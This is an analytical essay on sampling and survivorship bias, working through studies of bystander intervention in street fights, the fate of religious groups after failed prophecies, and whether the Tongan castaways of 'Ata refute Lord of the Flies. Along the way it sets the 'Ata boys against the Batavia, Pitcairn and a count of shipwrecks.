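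Philpot and colleagues took their cases from street cameras in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, a small city in the north of England. The cities' camera operators had the same instructions to record every incident of public aggression, from animated disagreements to serious violence. This produced 1,225 clips. The researchers kept those that showed a conflict between at least two people in an inner city, had a clear and nearly unbroken picture, and began before any police or paramedics were there. They dropped duplicates, robberies, begging and drug deals, which left 219 clips. Before analysing them, they calculated that about 210 would be enough to detect a modest effect of crowd size, so they didn't need to relax the rules to include poorer clips.

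Four assistants then coded the clips using a written codebook. An intervener was anyone who made a calming gesture or touch, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, consoled a victim, or gave practical help to someone who was hurt. Twenty-four of the clips were coded twice, and the two sets of counts agreed well.

At least one bystander intervened in 199 of the 219 conflicts (90.9%), and the average was nearly four interveners per conflict. If the 219 were a random sample of such conflicts, the lower bound on the intervention rate would be about 87%. The published result also includes the exceptions, twenty conflicts in which nobody intervened on this definition.

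Earlier researchers had counted the same sort of thing in other records and got very different answers.

| Record | Which conflicts got into it | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official files | Killings and assaults that ended in a prison sentence | A bystander tried to mediate | 10.8% |
| Observers in bars | Aggression that an observer noticed | A bystander tried to calm things | 26.2% to 39.5% |
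| Police case files | Public assaults that reached the police | A bystander intervened | 73.8% |
| Street cameras | Conflicts of any severity that an operator recorded | Any calming, blocking, consoling or practical help | 90.9% |

The lowest figure comes from *Situational Factors in Disputes Leading to Criminal Violence* (1983), in which Richard Felson and Henry Steadman analysed 159 homicides and assaults. They included only cases in which somebody had gone to prison. If a friend pulls two men apart before the first punch, nobody goes to prison. The sample therefore left out many of the conflicts in which help had worked.

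Selection on that scale can badly distort a figure, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. To turn a true rate of 90.9% into 10.8% by selection alone, conflicts without an intervener would have to be about eighty times as likely to end in a prison sentence as conflicts with one. The definition of an intervener must explain part of the gap. Felson and Steadman counted mediators, and in another version of the study, with 155 incidents, they found that third parties joined in as antagonists more often than they mediated. What the police wrote down would matter as well, since an officer building a case against a killer has little reason to record who tried to stop the fight.

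In that version they also found that mediation, when somebody tried it, did not seem to affect whether the victim was killed. Every incident in their files had ended in serious violence, so cases where mediation had prevented it were missing, and the finding does not show that mediation is useless.

The bar figures have a different weakness. *Third party involvement in barroom conflicts* (2013) reports on 860 incidents of verbal and physical aggression, observed over 503 nights in 87 large bars and clubs in Toronto. An observer in a packed club can easily miss a small intervention, such as a hand on a shoulder. Third parties also got involved more often when the aggression was worse, so a sample with many mild arguments should show less intervention. Severity cannot be the whole explanation, since the camera operators also recorded mild arguments. Philpot and colleagues think the earlier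 figures were too low because observers and case files both miss a good deal.

The camera figure could itself be too high, because Philpot and colleagues counted some small acts as help, such as a single open-handed gesture. They checked whether consoling a victim had inflated the total, and in a random sample of 85 clips found only one where nobody gave any other help. They also missed some help, such as a shout of "I'm calling the police", because the cameras recorded no sound.

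A more serious problem, if we are interested in strangers, is that the researchers counted everyone except the two original antagonists as a bystander, including friends. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research that uses digital records, reports that other work on real incidents has found that social relations help to predict who intervenes. So the person who pulls a drunk man away from a fight may well be the friend he came out with. The bystander study shows that a person in a city-centre quarrel will very probably get some help, but it doesn't show how often that help comes from a stranger, which is what the man at dinner was talking about.

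It also leaves out his kind of case, because Philpot and colleagues excluded traffic accidents. They had no cameras in Cape Town's townships, where public crime is much more common, or at football matches or on campuses. A street camera would not have recorded the second attack on Kitty Genovese, which took place in a stairwell.

The number of cases also depends on the claim. The 219 clips are 219 cases for the claim that somebody usually steps in during conflicts in the centres of these three cities, but closer to three for the same claim about city centres in general, because clips from one city share the same police, bars and habits. In all three cities, somebody usually stepped in, and Philpot and colleagues found no significant difference between them, even though people feel much less safe in Cape Town. That is encouraging, but three out of three gives a lower bound of 37% on the share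 of cities where the claim holds, and nobody chose the cities at random.

Even when bystanders intervene, they do not always succeed. *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists* reports earlier findings that calm interventions tend to reduce violence, while aggressive ones tend to increase it. In 2020, bystanders in Minneapolis pleaded with the police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck, but Floyd died. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* points out that a high rate of intervention does not explain why some interventions work and others fail.

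### More help from less helpful people

Somebody can step in at nine conflicts out of ten even if each person is less likely to help when others are present, largely because there are more people who might help. By the earlier calculation for the seizure experiment, five reluctant listeners would together have been about as likely to produce a helper as one listener alone. Latané himself wrote in 1981 that there is "a purely mechanical potential for getting more help with more people".

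A street crowd can improve the victim's chances of getting help much more. Suppose a lone bystander would step in half the time, and each of sixteen bystanders, deciding independently, would do so only 15% of the time. The victim would then get help from the crowd about 93% of the time. Each person's chance of stepping in would have to drop below about 4% before the victim was worse off with the crowd than with the lone bystander.

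The camera study fits this pattern. Conflicts had on average about 16 bystanders, of whom 3.76 intervened, or only about 23%. If 16 people each had a 23% chance of intervening and acted independently, at least one would intervene about 98% of the time. The actual figure of 90.9% is lower partly because some conflicts had far fewer than 16 bystanders. People at the same scene may also behave alike, so that several intervene or nobody does. This is the same dependence that reduced the twelve guards to 1.8.

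Philpot and colleagues found that each extra bystander multiplied the odds of intervention by about 1.1, after adjusting for the conflict's length. If the odds are 10 to 1 with 16 bystanders, the chance of help is about 79% with 6 and 96% with 26. The researchers could not run an experiment, so something else about busy places may explain part of the increase. But Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of older experiments also found that larger groups gave more help when bystanders were apart but knew about each other.

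The camera study did not test whether each person became less willing to help as the crowd grew, so its result neither confirms nor refutes the bystander effect. In violent emergencies, the result and the effect may not conflict much. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* interprets the 2011 analysis by Fischer and colleagues as showing that the effect does not hold when an emergency is violent or dangerous, and can even reverse. That is a stronger reading than "the effect was weaker", and the camera study can't show which reading is right.

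### Groups that outlived their prophecies

Street cameras record a conflict whether or not anybody helps, but for many questions about human nature, whether a case gets recorded depends on how it turned out. *Survivorship bias* is the distortion that arises when only cases that lasted or left records can be found. For example, an investment company that quietly closes its worst funds can truthfully report that the funds it still runs have done well.

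Scholars of religion face this problem when they ask what happens to a group whose prophecy fails. The Martin group, which waited for flying saucers in 1954, is one case, and the obvious next step is to find the others and count how many survived.

In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), the American historian of religion Melton concluded that groups do not generally disintegrate after a failed prediction, and that "times of testing tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". He rejected the claim that believers respond by recruiting harder, which he thought later studies had failed to confirm. He argued that they reinterpret the prophecy as having come true invisibly, and gather to restore one another's faith.

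One of his striking examples is the English prophet Joanna Southcott, who announced in 1814, aged 64, that she would bear a holy child. She showed signs of pregnancy but died without producing a baby, and a follower explained that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. After Christ failed to return in 1844, some of the Millerites came to believe that he had instead entered a new part of the heavenly sanctuary on the predicted day. They became the Seventh-day Adventists, who now number in the millions. The Universal Link, a network of spiritual groups, expected a cosmic revelation involving nuclear energy by Christmas morning 1967, and some members later decided that it had come as an outpouring of spiritual energy. In an American Pentecostal group, about 135 people spent 42 days in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear war. They came out praising God and concluded that he had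 been testing them.

In 1999 the Canadian sociologist Lorne Dawson also reviewed the literature and concluded, in a passage Kelly quotes, that Festinger and his colleagues were right to predict that "many groups will survive the failure of prophecy". "Many" is a weaker claim than Melton's "generally", because many groups could survive even if most did not. Readers seldom distinguish the two claims. When a Californian ministry's predicted Judgment Day passed without incident in 2011, The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, listed both reviews and a study of a Jewish messianic movement. It told reporters that true believers were unlikely to disappear entirely or at once, and would "redouble their faith".

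Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that Melton and Dawson were wrong. His first objection is that surviving groups are easier to find. A group that breaks up within a month leaves historians little evidence, while one that lasts has members, buildings and a newsletter.

Suppose a hundred groups predict the end of the world and thirty survive after the prediction fails. If historians can find nine in ten of the survivors but only one in ten of the others, they will have 27 groups that survived and seven that did not. They will report in good faith that 79% of groups survive, when the true figure is 30%. A bigger search of the same archives would not help, because it would find survivors in the same proportion.

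He also objects that Melton and Dawson misread the cases they did have. Both counted the Martin group as a survivor, although it broke up within weeks. Melton notes that Martin was still a leader among people who believed in contact with flying saucers, but that is evidence that her career survived, not that her group did. Dawson listed the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, although according to his own source it no longer existed.

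Of the five groups that Kelly counts in Melton's article, he reports that two disintegrated immediately, one lost a great many members and one left no trace that would settle its fate. That leaves one clear survivor. If the shrunken group also counts, and the untraceable one happened to last, there are three. So between one and three of the five survived, and five cases can establish "most" only if all of them agree. (Melton himself says that he gave four examples. He mentions the Martin group separately.)

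Coding is as much of a problem here as it was with street fights. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that Miller's movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton replied that the movement still had several million members. Miller confessed his error, and some of his followers built a new church on a new doctrine. Whether that counts as survival depends on what "survive" means, and a reviewer has to settle that before counting.

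He also has to say how long after the disappointment he will check on each group, because a group that is still active after three weeks may no longer exist after three years. Melton took the Universal Link's recovery from a book published in 1968, within about a year of the disappointment. The record of the Pentecostal group covers the weeks after it left the shelters.

Researchers could avoid survivorship bias by listing groups before the predicted date arrives, for example from newspaper reports, and then visiting all of them five years later. They would report any groups they couldn't trace as unknown, so that readers could count them as either survivors or failures. Individual studies made around the time of the event come closest to this, and they don't favour Melton's view. Robert Balch and colleagues followed a Baha'i group whose predicted apocalypse did not come, and reported in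 1983 that the failure reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm.

The Jehovah's Witnesses, whom Melton mentions as a further source of examples, illustrate both this bias and the problem of dependence. They have predicted the end several times and still exist, and they are the kind of group that a historian is bound to find. Their failed dates are not independent cases of survival, because they all belong to one organisation, with one hierarchy and long practice in explaining disappointments.

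Kelly then argues that, even without correcting for this bias, the most common outcome in the published case studies is that the group dies. If survivors are over-represented in those studies and deaths still outnumber them, the true share of deaths should be higher still. This reasoning is sound if the bias runs only in that direction, but it might not, because spectacular collapses also attract scholars. Kelly decided how to code the cases himself, as Melton and Dawson did. A second coder with no stake in the dispute would make all three counts more convincing.

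The title *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* also claims more than "most groups die afterwards". It is generic, and the Seventh-day Adventists are a very large exception to it. It is also causal, so it needs a comparison with similar groups that made no dated prediction. Kelly quotes Greg Eghigian, a historian of the flying-saucer movement, who found that local saucer clubs came and went quickly, some within a few months. If most such clubs would have closed anyway, failed prophecies may have ended fewer of them than it seems. Kelly does make one comparison, arguing that groups which drew their prophecies from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, fared better than groups that relied on a leader's personal revelations or psychic powers. That would help to explain the Adventists, who could go back to the Bible when their date passed, whereas Martin's followers had only her messages.

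## A complete example: castaways and human nature

*Lord of the Flies*, a 1954 novel by the English schoolmaster William Golding, is about British schoolboys who survive a plane crash on a deserted island. They elect a leader and agree to keep a signal fire burning. Soon most of them are painting their faces and hunting, and three boys are dead by the time a naval officer comes ashore. The book has sold tens of millions of copies, and many readers have taken it as a lesson in what people are like without rules.

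In *Humankind* (2020), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman answers *Lord of the Flies* with a true story. In June 1965 six Tongan schoolboys stole a fishing boat, lost their sail and rudder in a storm, and drifted for eight days to 'Ata, a steep uninhabited island in the Pacific. They lived there for 15 months, sharing the work and settling their quarrels, until the Australian captain Peter Warner found them in September 1966. *The Guardian* ran an extract in May 2020 that got more than seven million hits in four days, according to Global Voices' *Where's the Pacific voice in the viral real Lord of the Flies* (2020).

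### What the six boys are supposed to prove

People have drawn conclusions of very different strength from this story. InSight+ (2020), an Australian medical magazine, drew one of the weakest, taking the story as a reminder that people are capable of both high ideals and savagery. One case is enough to prove that people are capable of high ideals, but hardly anyone doubted that they are capable of either.

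Bregman's own wording varies. In his chapter on the boys, reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post as *The Real Lord of the Flies* (2021), he writes that the story shows "how much stronger we are if we can lean on each other", but concedes that "it's only one story". After the BBC broadcast a new version of the novel, Bregman, in *The real Lord of the Flies will restore your faith in humanity*, called the events on 'Ata the "exact opposite" of Golding's plot and said that "the real lesson is the opposite", but added that he did not think the boys were representative of all children. These statements are hard to reconcile. The lesson people take from Golding is about human nature, so the opposite lesson is too. Six boys can support it only if they are representative of many other people.

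*Humankind* as a whole makes a larger claim, which the essay review *Humankind, human nature, and misanthropy* quotes as "most people, deep down, are pretty decent". This is a claim about a proportion, and Bregman supports it with plenty of other evidence in the book, so it doesn't depend on 'Ata alone. The headline of The Conversation's *Lord of the Flies real-life story shows how humans are hard-wired* goes further, since "hard-wired" implies that people are born helpful. But the article's author, the philosopher Vittorio Bufacchi, warned against drawing any conclusion about human nature from one case study, so a reader who saw only the headline would have drawn the kind of conclusion he warned against.

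"Decent" is also hard to test. A review in The Philosopher points out that Heinrich Himmler thought his SS men had remained decent while they murdered Jews. For castaways, a testable definition might be that nobody seriously injures anybody else, and that the group feeds and looks after members who cannot work. A stranger could apply that definition to any island without knowing which side of the argument the result would help.

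### Golding's novel is not a case

*Lord of the Flies* is fiction, so it can't prove anything about real boys, however convincing its characters are. A reader whose only reason for expecting children to turn savage is the novel has no evidence for that belief. This would be true even if nobody had heard of the 'Ata castaways.

*William Golding in the news*, published by William Golding Limited, objects that the novel is an allegory, so using the Tongan boys against it is "at best flawed". The political theorist Terrell Carver, a director of the same company, calls it a cliché to read the novel as a parable about human nature. If they are right, the boys can't refute the novel, but the novel isn't evidence about how boys behave either. Golding himself seems to have been making a claim about real boys. By Bregman's account, he told his wife that he wanted to show how boys on an island "would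 really behave", and he later wrote that "our nature compels us to make a muck of it". If "compels" allows no exceptions, one peaceful island is enough to refute that claim.

Bregman also tells readers that Golding drank, beat his children and said he understood the Nazis. That may explain why Golding wrote such a bleak book, but it has no bearing on whether real boys stranded on an island behave like the boys in the novel.

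### What happened on 'Ata

The outline of the story is well documented. Warner radioed the boys' names to the Tongan capital, Nuku'alofa, and a tearful operator replied that their families had already held funerals. The police then arrested the boys over the stolen boat. The Melbourne newspaper *The Age* reported the rescue within four weeks.

The six boys are the only witnesses to the 15 months, and three of them have given interviews in recent years. Mano Totau spoke to a Tongan newspaper for Vaipulu's *Castaway, Mano Totau returns to ‘Ata* (2025), and had told his story four years earlier in VICE's *I Spent 15 Months Shipwrecked on an Uninhabited Island*. Sione Fataua spoke to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ for *The true story of six Tongan teenage castaways in 1965* (2020), and Tevita Siola'a spoke to TVNZ. Their accounts differ from Bregman's, and sometimes from one another.

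| Detail | Bregman's chapter | The survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 13 to 16 | Totau in 2025: 13, 16, 18, 18, 19 and 19. In 2021: 15 to 19 |
| School | A strict Catholic boarding school | Totau: Anglican, and not a boarding school |
| Why they left | Boredom | Totau: to see how big Fiji was. Siola'a: they had sold their rugby boots and feared punishment |
| The first two months | No mention of a split | Totau: three boys went off and left the other three |
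| The fire | Burned for more than a year | Totau: it took three months to light |
| Quarrels | Time apart, then an apology | Fataua: they talked, and did not fight. Totau: they had "disagreements and fights" |

Most of this makes no difference to the argument. Boys can cooperate whether their school is Catholic or Anglican, and people remember their motives differently after half a century. The story has become a little neater with retelling, and Bregman now says that the boys kept their fire burning "the entire time". Some of Warner's anecdotes may be exaggerated too. He told Bregman that the television crew who went back to 'Ata with the boys could not swim, but a commenter below the reprint, who says he was in the crew, writes that there were two of them and both could swim.

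The boys' ages matter because Bregman offers them as "real children". If Totau's latest list is right, four of the six were 18 or 19 and only one was under 16. The list isn't conclusive, because accounts give Totau's own age at the time as 15, 16 or 19. But Golding's boys are no older than about twelve and have no adults with them, whereas Totau says that the two oldest boys on 'Ata helped to keep the peace, so they may have partly filled the role of adults.

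Fataua had badly burned his leg with boiling seawater on the boat and could not walk when the boys landed. Totau says that three of the others disappeared into the island on the first night, while he and Kolo Fekitoa stayed behind. For two months, Totau climbed up and down every day to bring Fataua food. This split counts against the boys as an example of solidarity, because half the group was not looking after its injured member during that time. But nursing Fataua is also the best evidence of kindness in the story. Selfish people might share a garden because they need one another's labour, but they would gain little from feeding someone who might never walk again.

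Physical evidence supports the main points. Warner wrote in his memoirs that he found a food garden, hollowed-out tree trunks for rainwater, chicken pens and a badminton court. Another boy, Fatai Latu, had broken his leg in a fall, and it had healed. All six came off the island alive and later worked together on Warner's fishing boat. Only the boys can say whether there was serious violence. No survivor has reported any, and Totau, who volunteers the unflattering details, says they banned it.

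### Who tells the story

In *The real Tongan boys of ‘Ata* (2020), Meleika Gesa, a Tongan and Torres Strait Islander writer, criticised the *Guardian* extract for centring on the white captain and leaving out what the boys thought. The version she had heard as a child did not focus on the rescuer. Bregman replied that the version in his book is twice as long and that he had interviewed both Totau and Fataua. Totau did not share all of Gesa's objections. When others complained that Warner held the rights to the story, Totau told them to "shut up and forget about it", according to RNZ's *Concerns over a tale of shipwrecked Tongans* (2020).

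Part of this dispute is about fairness and ownership, which evidence on human nature can't settle, but Gesa also offers a rival explanation. She says that Tongans learn from the beginning to share, to treat everyone like family and to survive together, and that the boys used Tongan medicine to treat Latu's leg. If the boys cooperated because of their upbringing, 'Ata is evidence about a Tongan upbringing more than about human beings in general. She supports this mainly with generic claims about Tongans and stories from her own family, so she hasn't shown that the upbringing made the difference. Bregman's account can't rule it out either, because all six boys grew up in Tonga.

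### How Bregman found them

Bregman has described in unusual detail how he searched for a real counterpart to Golding's novel. He had already published an article arguing that children alone on an island would behave much better than the boys in the novel, and readers objected that all his examples came from homes, schools and summer camps. He then tried search terms such as "Kids shipwrecked" and "Real-life Lord of the Flies".

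An obscure blog led Bregman to a 1988 book by the anarchist Colin Ward, who had taken the story from a report by the Italian politician Susanna Agnelli. The report misprinted the year as 1977, so he found nothing until he mistyped a year in a newspaper archive and came upon the article in *The Age*.

To his credit, he searched for a situation rather than an outcome, so he might have found a massacre. But he had already told readers what he expected, and nobody can know whether he would have written a chapter about a massacre. He may also have had few cases to choose from. PLEA's *Solidarity and Friendship*, a lesson for Canadian schools, calls 'Ata the only known example of a group of young people shipwrecked on an island. If there was only one case to choose from, it is as good evidence as a case drawn at random.

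But other people had chosen the story before Bregman did. An anarchist has an obvious use for an example of children who governed themselves, and the blog introduced it with the boys' pact never to quarrel. A grim story might not have reached Bregman the same way. Tongan shipwrecks have also received uneven attention, and Lolohea, in *Tuaikaepau*, describes another as "forgotten" beside the story of the six boys.

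Survivorship bias is a more serious problem. If the boys had killed one another in their second month, their families would still have held funerals for six boys lost at sea, and nobody would have written about 'Ata. Any other group of children that destroyed itself on an uninhabited island would also be missing from the record.

### How much such groups differ

The boys on 'Ata had several advantages that another group might lack:

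- **Friendship.** They knew one another from school, and according to PLEA all six came from the same small island, Ha'afeva.
- **Faith.** They prayed together every morning and evening, and Fataua, who often acted as mediator, credits God with keeping them from fighting.
- **Food.** Slavers had emptied the island in the 1860s, but the islanders' chickens, taro and bananas had run wild. Fataua remembers being able to eat whatever they wanted.
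- **Numbers.** Six people can all talk to one another, and can't easily form rival camps.
- **Skill.** Totau could weave coconut fronds into walls, and others could handle a boat.

These advantages make 'Ata an easier test of cooperation than it looks. Even a pessimist might expect a well-fed group of devout friends, with two respected older members, to manage. The boys were close to death when they landed, ate their food raw for three months, and were frantic with thirst during a dry summer, but hardship can push people together as well as apart. Totau told an interviewer that people in that position have to work together to survive, and a purely self-interested castaway would conclude the same.

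So a fair reader can't assume that boys on another island would have done the same. The best way to find out is to look at other islands, beginning with those where things went wrong.

### The *Batavia* and Pitcairn

In 1629 the *Batavia*, a Dutch East India Company ship, struck a reef off Western Australia. Most of the people aboard reached small islands nearby. On one of them, Beacon Island, order broke down quickly and about thirty people died of sickness or thirst within days, according to the Western Australian Museum. Jeronimus Cornelisz, a company merchant, then took charge, and his followers murdered more than a hundred of the survivors, including women and children, partly to make the supplies last.

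People helped one another there too. A maid named Wybrecht Claasen is said to have swum back to the wreck alone to look for water, and when rain came the survivors collected and rationed it. A party of soldiers on another island found water and held off Cornelisz's men until a rescue ship arrived. The murderers also cooperated with one another. Groups can cooperate without being decent, so a count of "groups that cooperated" could include the murderers too.

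The second case began in 1790, when nine mutineers from the British naval ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn, a remote Pacific island, with six Polynesian men and a group of Polynesian women. When an American ship called in 1808, only one of the fifteen men was still alive, and most of the others had died by violence. The men had fought over women, among other things. They are a poor match for the boys of 'Ata because they were hiding from the navy, not waiting for rescue, but they were just as far from any police. The conclusion also depends on how long one follows the case. Natural History's *Robinson Crusoe's Children* (1928) reported that the mutineers' descendants had kept their community together for almost 140 years.

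These two cases refute the claim that people always treat one another well when nobody is there to make them. They don't show how people usually behave, because both are famous for their horrors and anyone looking for an answer to Bregman would think of them first. Comparing two hand-picked disasters with one hand-picked success doesn't tell us which outcome is usual.

### Christakis's twenty wrecks

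The sociologist and physician Nicholas Christakis has come closest to a count, which he describes in *So This Is the (Real) Tale of Our Castaways* (Quillette, 2019), taken from his book *Blueprint*. He wanted to see what sort of society people make when an accident forces them to start one. More than 9,000 ships were wrecked between the sixteenth century and the arrival of modern navigation. In most wrecks everybody drowned, and survivors rarely reached land and set up camp. Christakis mapped 24 wrecks from 1500 to 1900 and concentrated on the 20 in which at least 19 people were stranded for at least two months.

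He could apply this rule without knowing how the castaways had behaved, which makes his set much better evidence than a list of favourites. He reports that "Violence and murder were not typical". The groups that did best usually had friendships and leaders who did not bully them, and there was usually evidence that their members helped one another. In 1855, for example, the *Julia Ann* struck a Pacific reef, leaving 51 people stranded for two months. During the wreck the captain had told an officer to leave a bag of 8,000 dollars behind and carry a girl ashore. He later rowed for help with nine volunteers, and all 51 survived.

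"Not typical" is vague, and Christakis does not say in *Quillette* how many of the 20 groups saw a killing. When Klein, a journalist, raised the subject of cannibalism, Christakis did give a figure: "Two out of the 20!" That is useful, but cannibalism is a poor substitute for violence. Cornelisz's men did not eat their victims, and starving people have eaten the bodies of companions who died naturally.

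Other groups are difficult to classify. In 1821 the *Blenden Hall* was wrecked on Inaccessible Island in the South Atlantic, and 70 people lived there for four months. They shared penguin meat and clothing so that nobody starved or froze. But the crew also attacked the passengers, and three rival parties competed for scarce timber to build boats. Christakis thinks leadership and cooperation were crucial to the group's survival, while someone who expected the worst of people could classify the same group as a failure. As in the dispute over failed prophecies, it would help if a second person with no stake in the answer also classified the cases.

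The case of the French slave ship *Utile* shows how conclusions about human nature can depend on which part of a group one looks at. The ship was wrecked in 1761 on Tromelin, a tiny island in the Indian Ocean. The sailors escaped, promising to send help to the 60 enslaved people they left behind. A ship came 15 years later and found seven women and a baby alive.

The count has at least three biases. The first comes from groups that died without leaving a record, and nobody knows how many there were. If 16 lost groups had all turned to cannibalism, the total would be 18 out of 36, or half. That is an extreme assumption, but with more than 9,000 wrecks nobody can rule out 16 missing groups. The second comes from the two-month minimum, which excludes groups that destroyed themselves sooner, as well as groups that were rescued quickly and may have behaved very well. The raft of the *Medusa*,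 where murder, hunger and the sea reduced 146 people to 15 in 1816, is excluded because it never reached land and drifted for only 13 days. The third is that much of the evidence comes from survivors' published accounts. Survivors had reason to make themselves look good, while their publishers were selling to readers who wanted thrills, so this bias could run in either direction.

Christakis accepts that his castaways were not a fair sample of humanity. Most were men, and many were sailors, soldiers, convicts or enslaved people who were used to strict command. None of the 20 groups was a small party of schoolboys. The 'Ata group was too small and too recent to meet his criteria, so his count is only indirect evidence about cases like it.

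It is also hard to tell whether good behaviour helped groups to survive or whether groups with plenty of supplies found it easier to behave well. Two wrecks on Auckland Island, south of New Zealand, in 1864 seem at first to be a good test. All five men of the *Grafton* survived for 19 months, while only three of the 19 who got ashore from the *Invercauld* were alive after a year. In *The Lockean State of Nature* (2021), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, the political scientist Larry Arnhart describes how the groups differed. The *Grafton*'s men wrote a constitution in the captain's Bible, elected him head of the "family" and kept the right to remove him. They also taught one another languages and mathematics in the evenings. The *Invercauld*'s captain did not lead his men, and some of them ate the dead.

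But the *Grafton*'s men landed in summer, with seals to eat and four months to prepare for winter. Their wreck stayed on the rocks, so they could salvage tools and timber. The other crew arrived at the start of winter, found no seals, and lost nearly everything when their ship broke up. Arnhart calls the pair almost a perfect natural experiment, which is hard to reconcile with his own list of ten factors. The groups also differed in size, five against nineteen, which is not on his list. The boys on 'Ata, who had chickens and bananas, resembled the *Grafton*'s men in luck as well as in conduct.

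### Did Bregman cherry-pick?

Several reviewers have accused *Humankind* of using evidence selectively. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* says that Bregman is "willing to aggressively cherry pick his data", though the example just before this remark is about comparisons between apes and toddlers, not castaways. An Acton Institute review says he leaves out "pivotal contradictory evidence". Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* (2020) accuses him of promoting a simple story that suits his own values. The LSE review (2021) notes that many of his case studies are about men, which is also true of the castaways here.

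Others disagree. Prospect praises him for sifting the evidence meticulously, and says he claims only that people have a "powerful preference for our good side", not that they are wholly good. In the comments on the forum post *Crabs in a bucket or links in a chain*, one reader quotes a review that calls his picture of peaceful hunter-gatherers "mythology". Another replies that his real argument is that systems of control bring out people's worst instincts, and considers it well supported.

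Whether he cherry-picked 'Ata depends on which cases he was generalising about. If he meant children alone on an island, he seems to have presented the only known case and told readers how he found it. That isn't cherry-picking, though drawing a lesson about children in general from it would still be hasty. If he meant people left to themselves, he had many more cases to choose from, and the six boys are the only real castaways in the chapter that *The Saturday Evening Post* reprinted. The *Batavia* is among the most famous shipwrecks in history, and *Blueprint* had come out the year before. Leaving out such cases fits the definition of cherry-picking, even if he did it unintentionally. His reminder that this is "only one story" shows readers that the evidence is thin, but not that there are stories on the other side.

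Being cut off from all authority does not always make people savage. Six teenage friends with enough to eat lived together for 15 months without any reported serious violence, and most of the larger shipwrecked groups that lasted long enough to leave a record seem to have had no murders.
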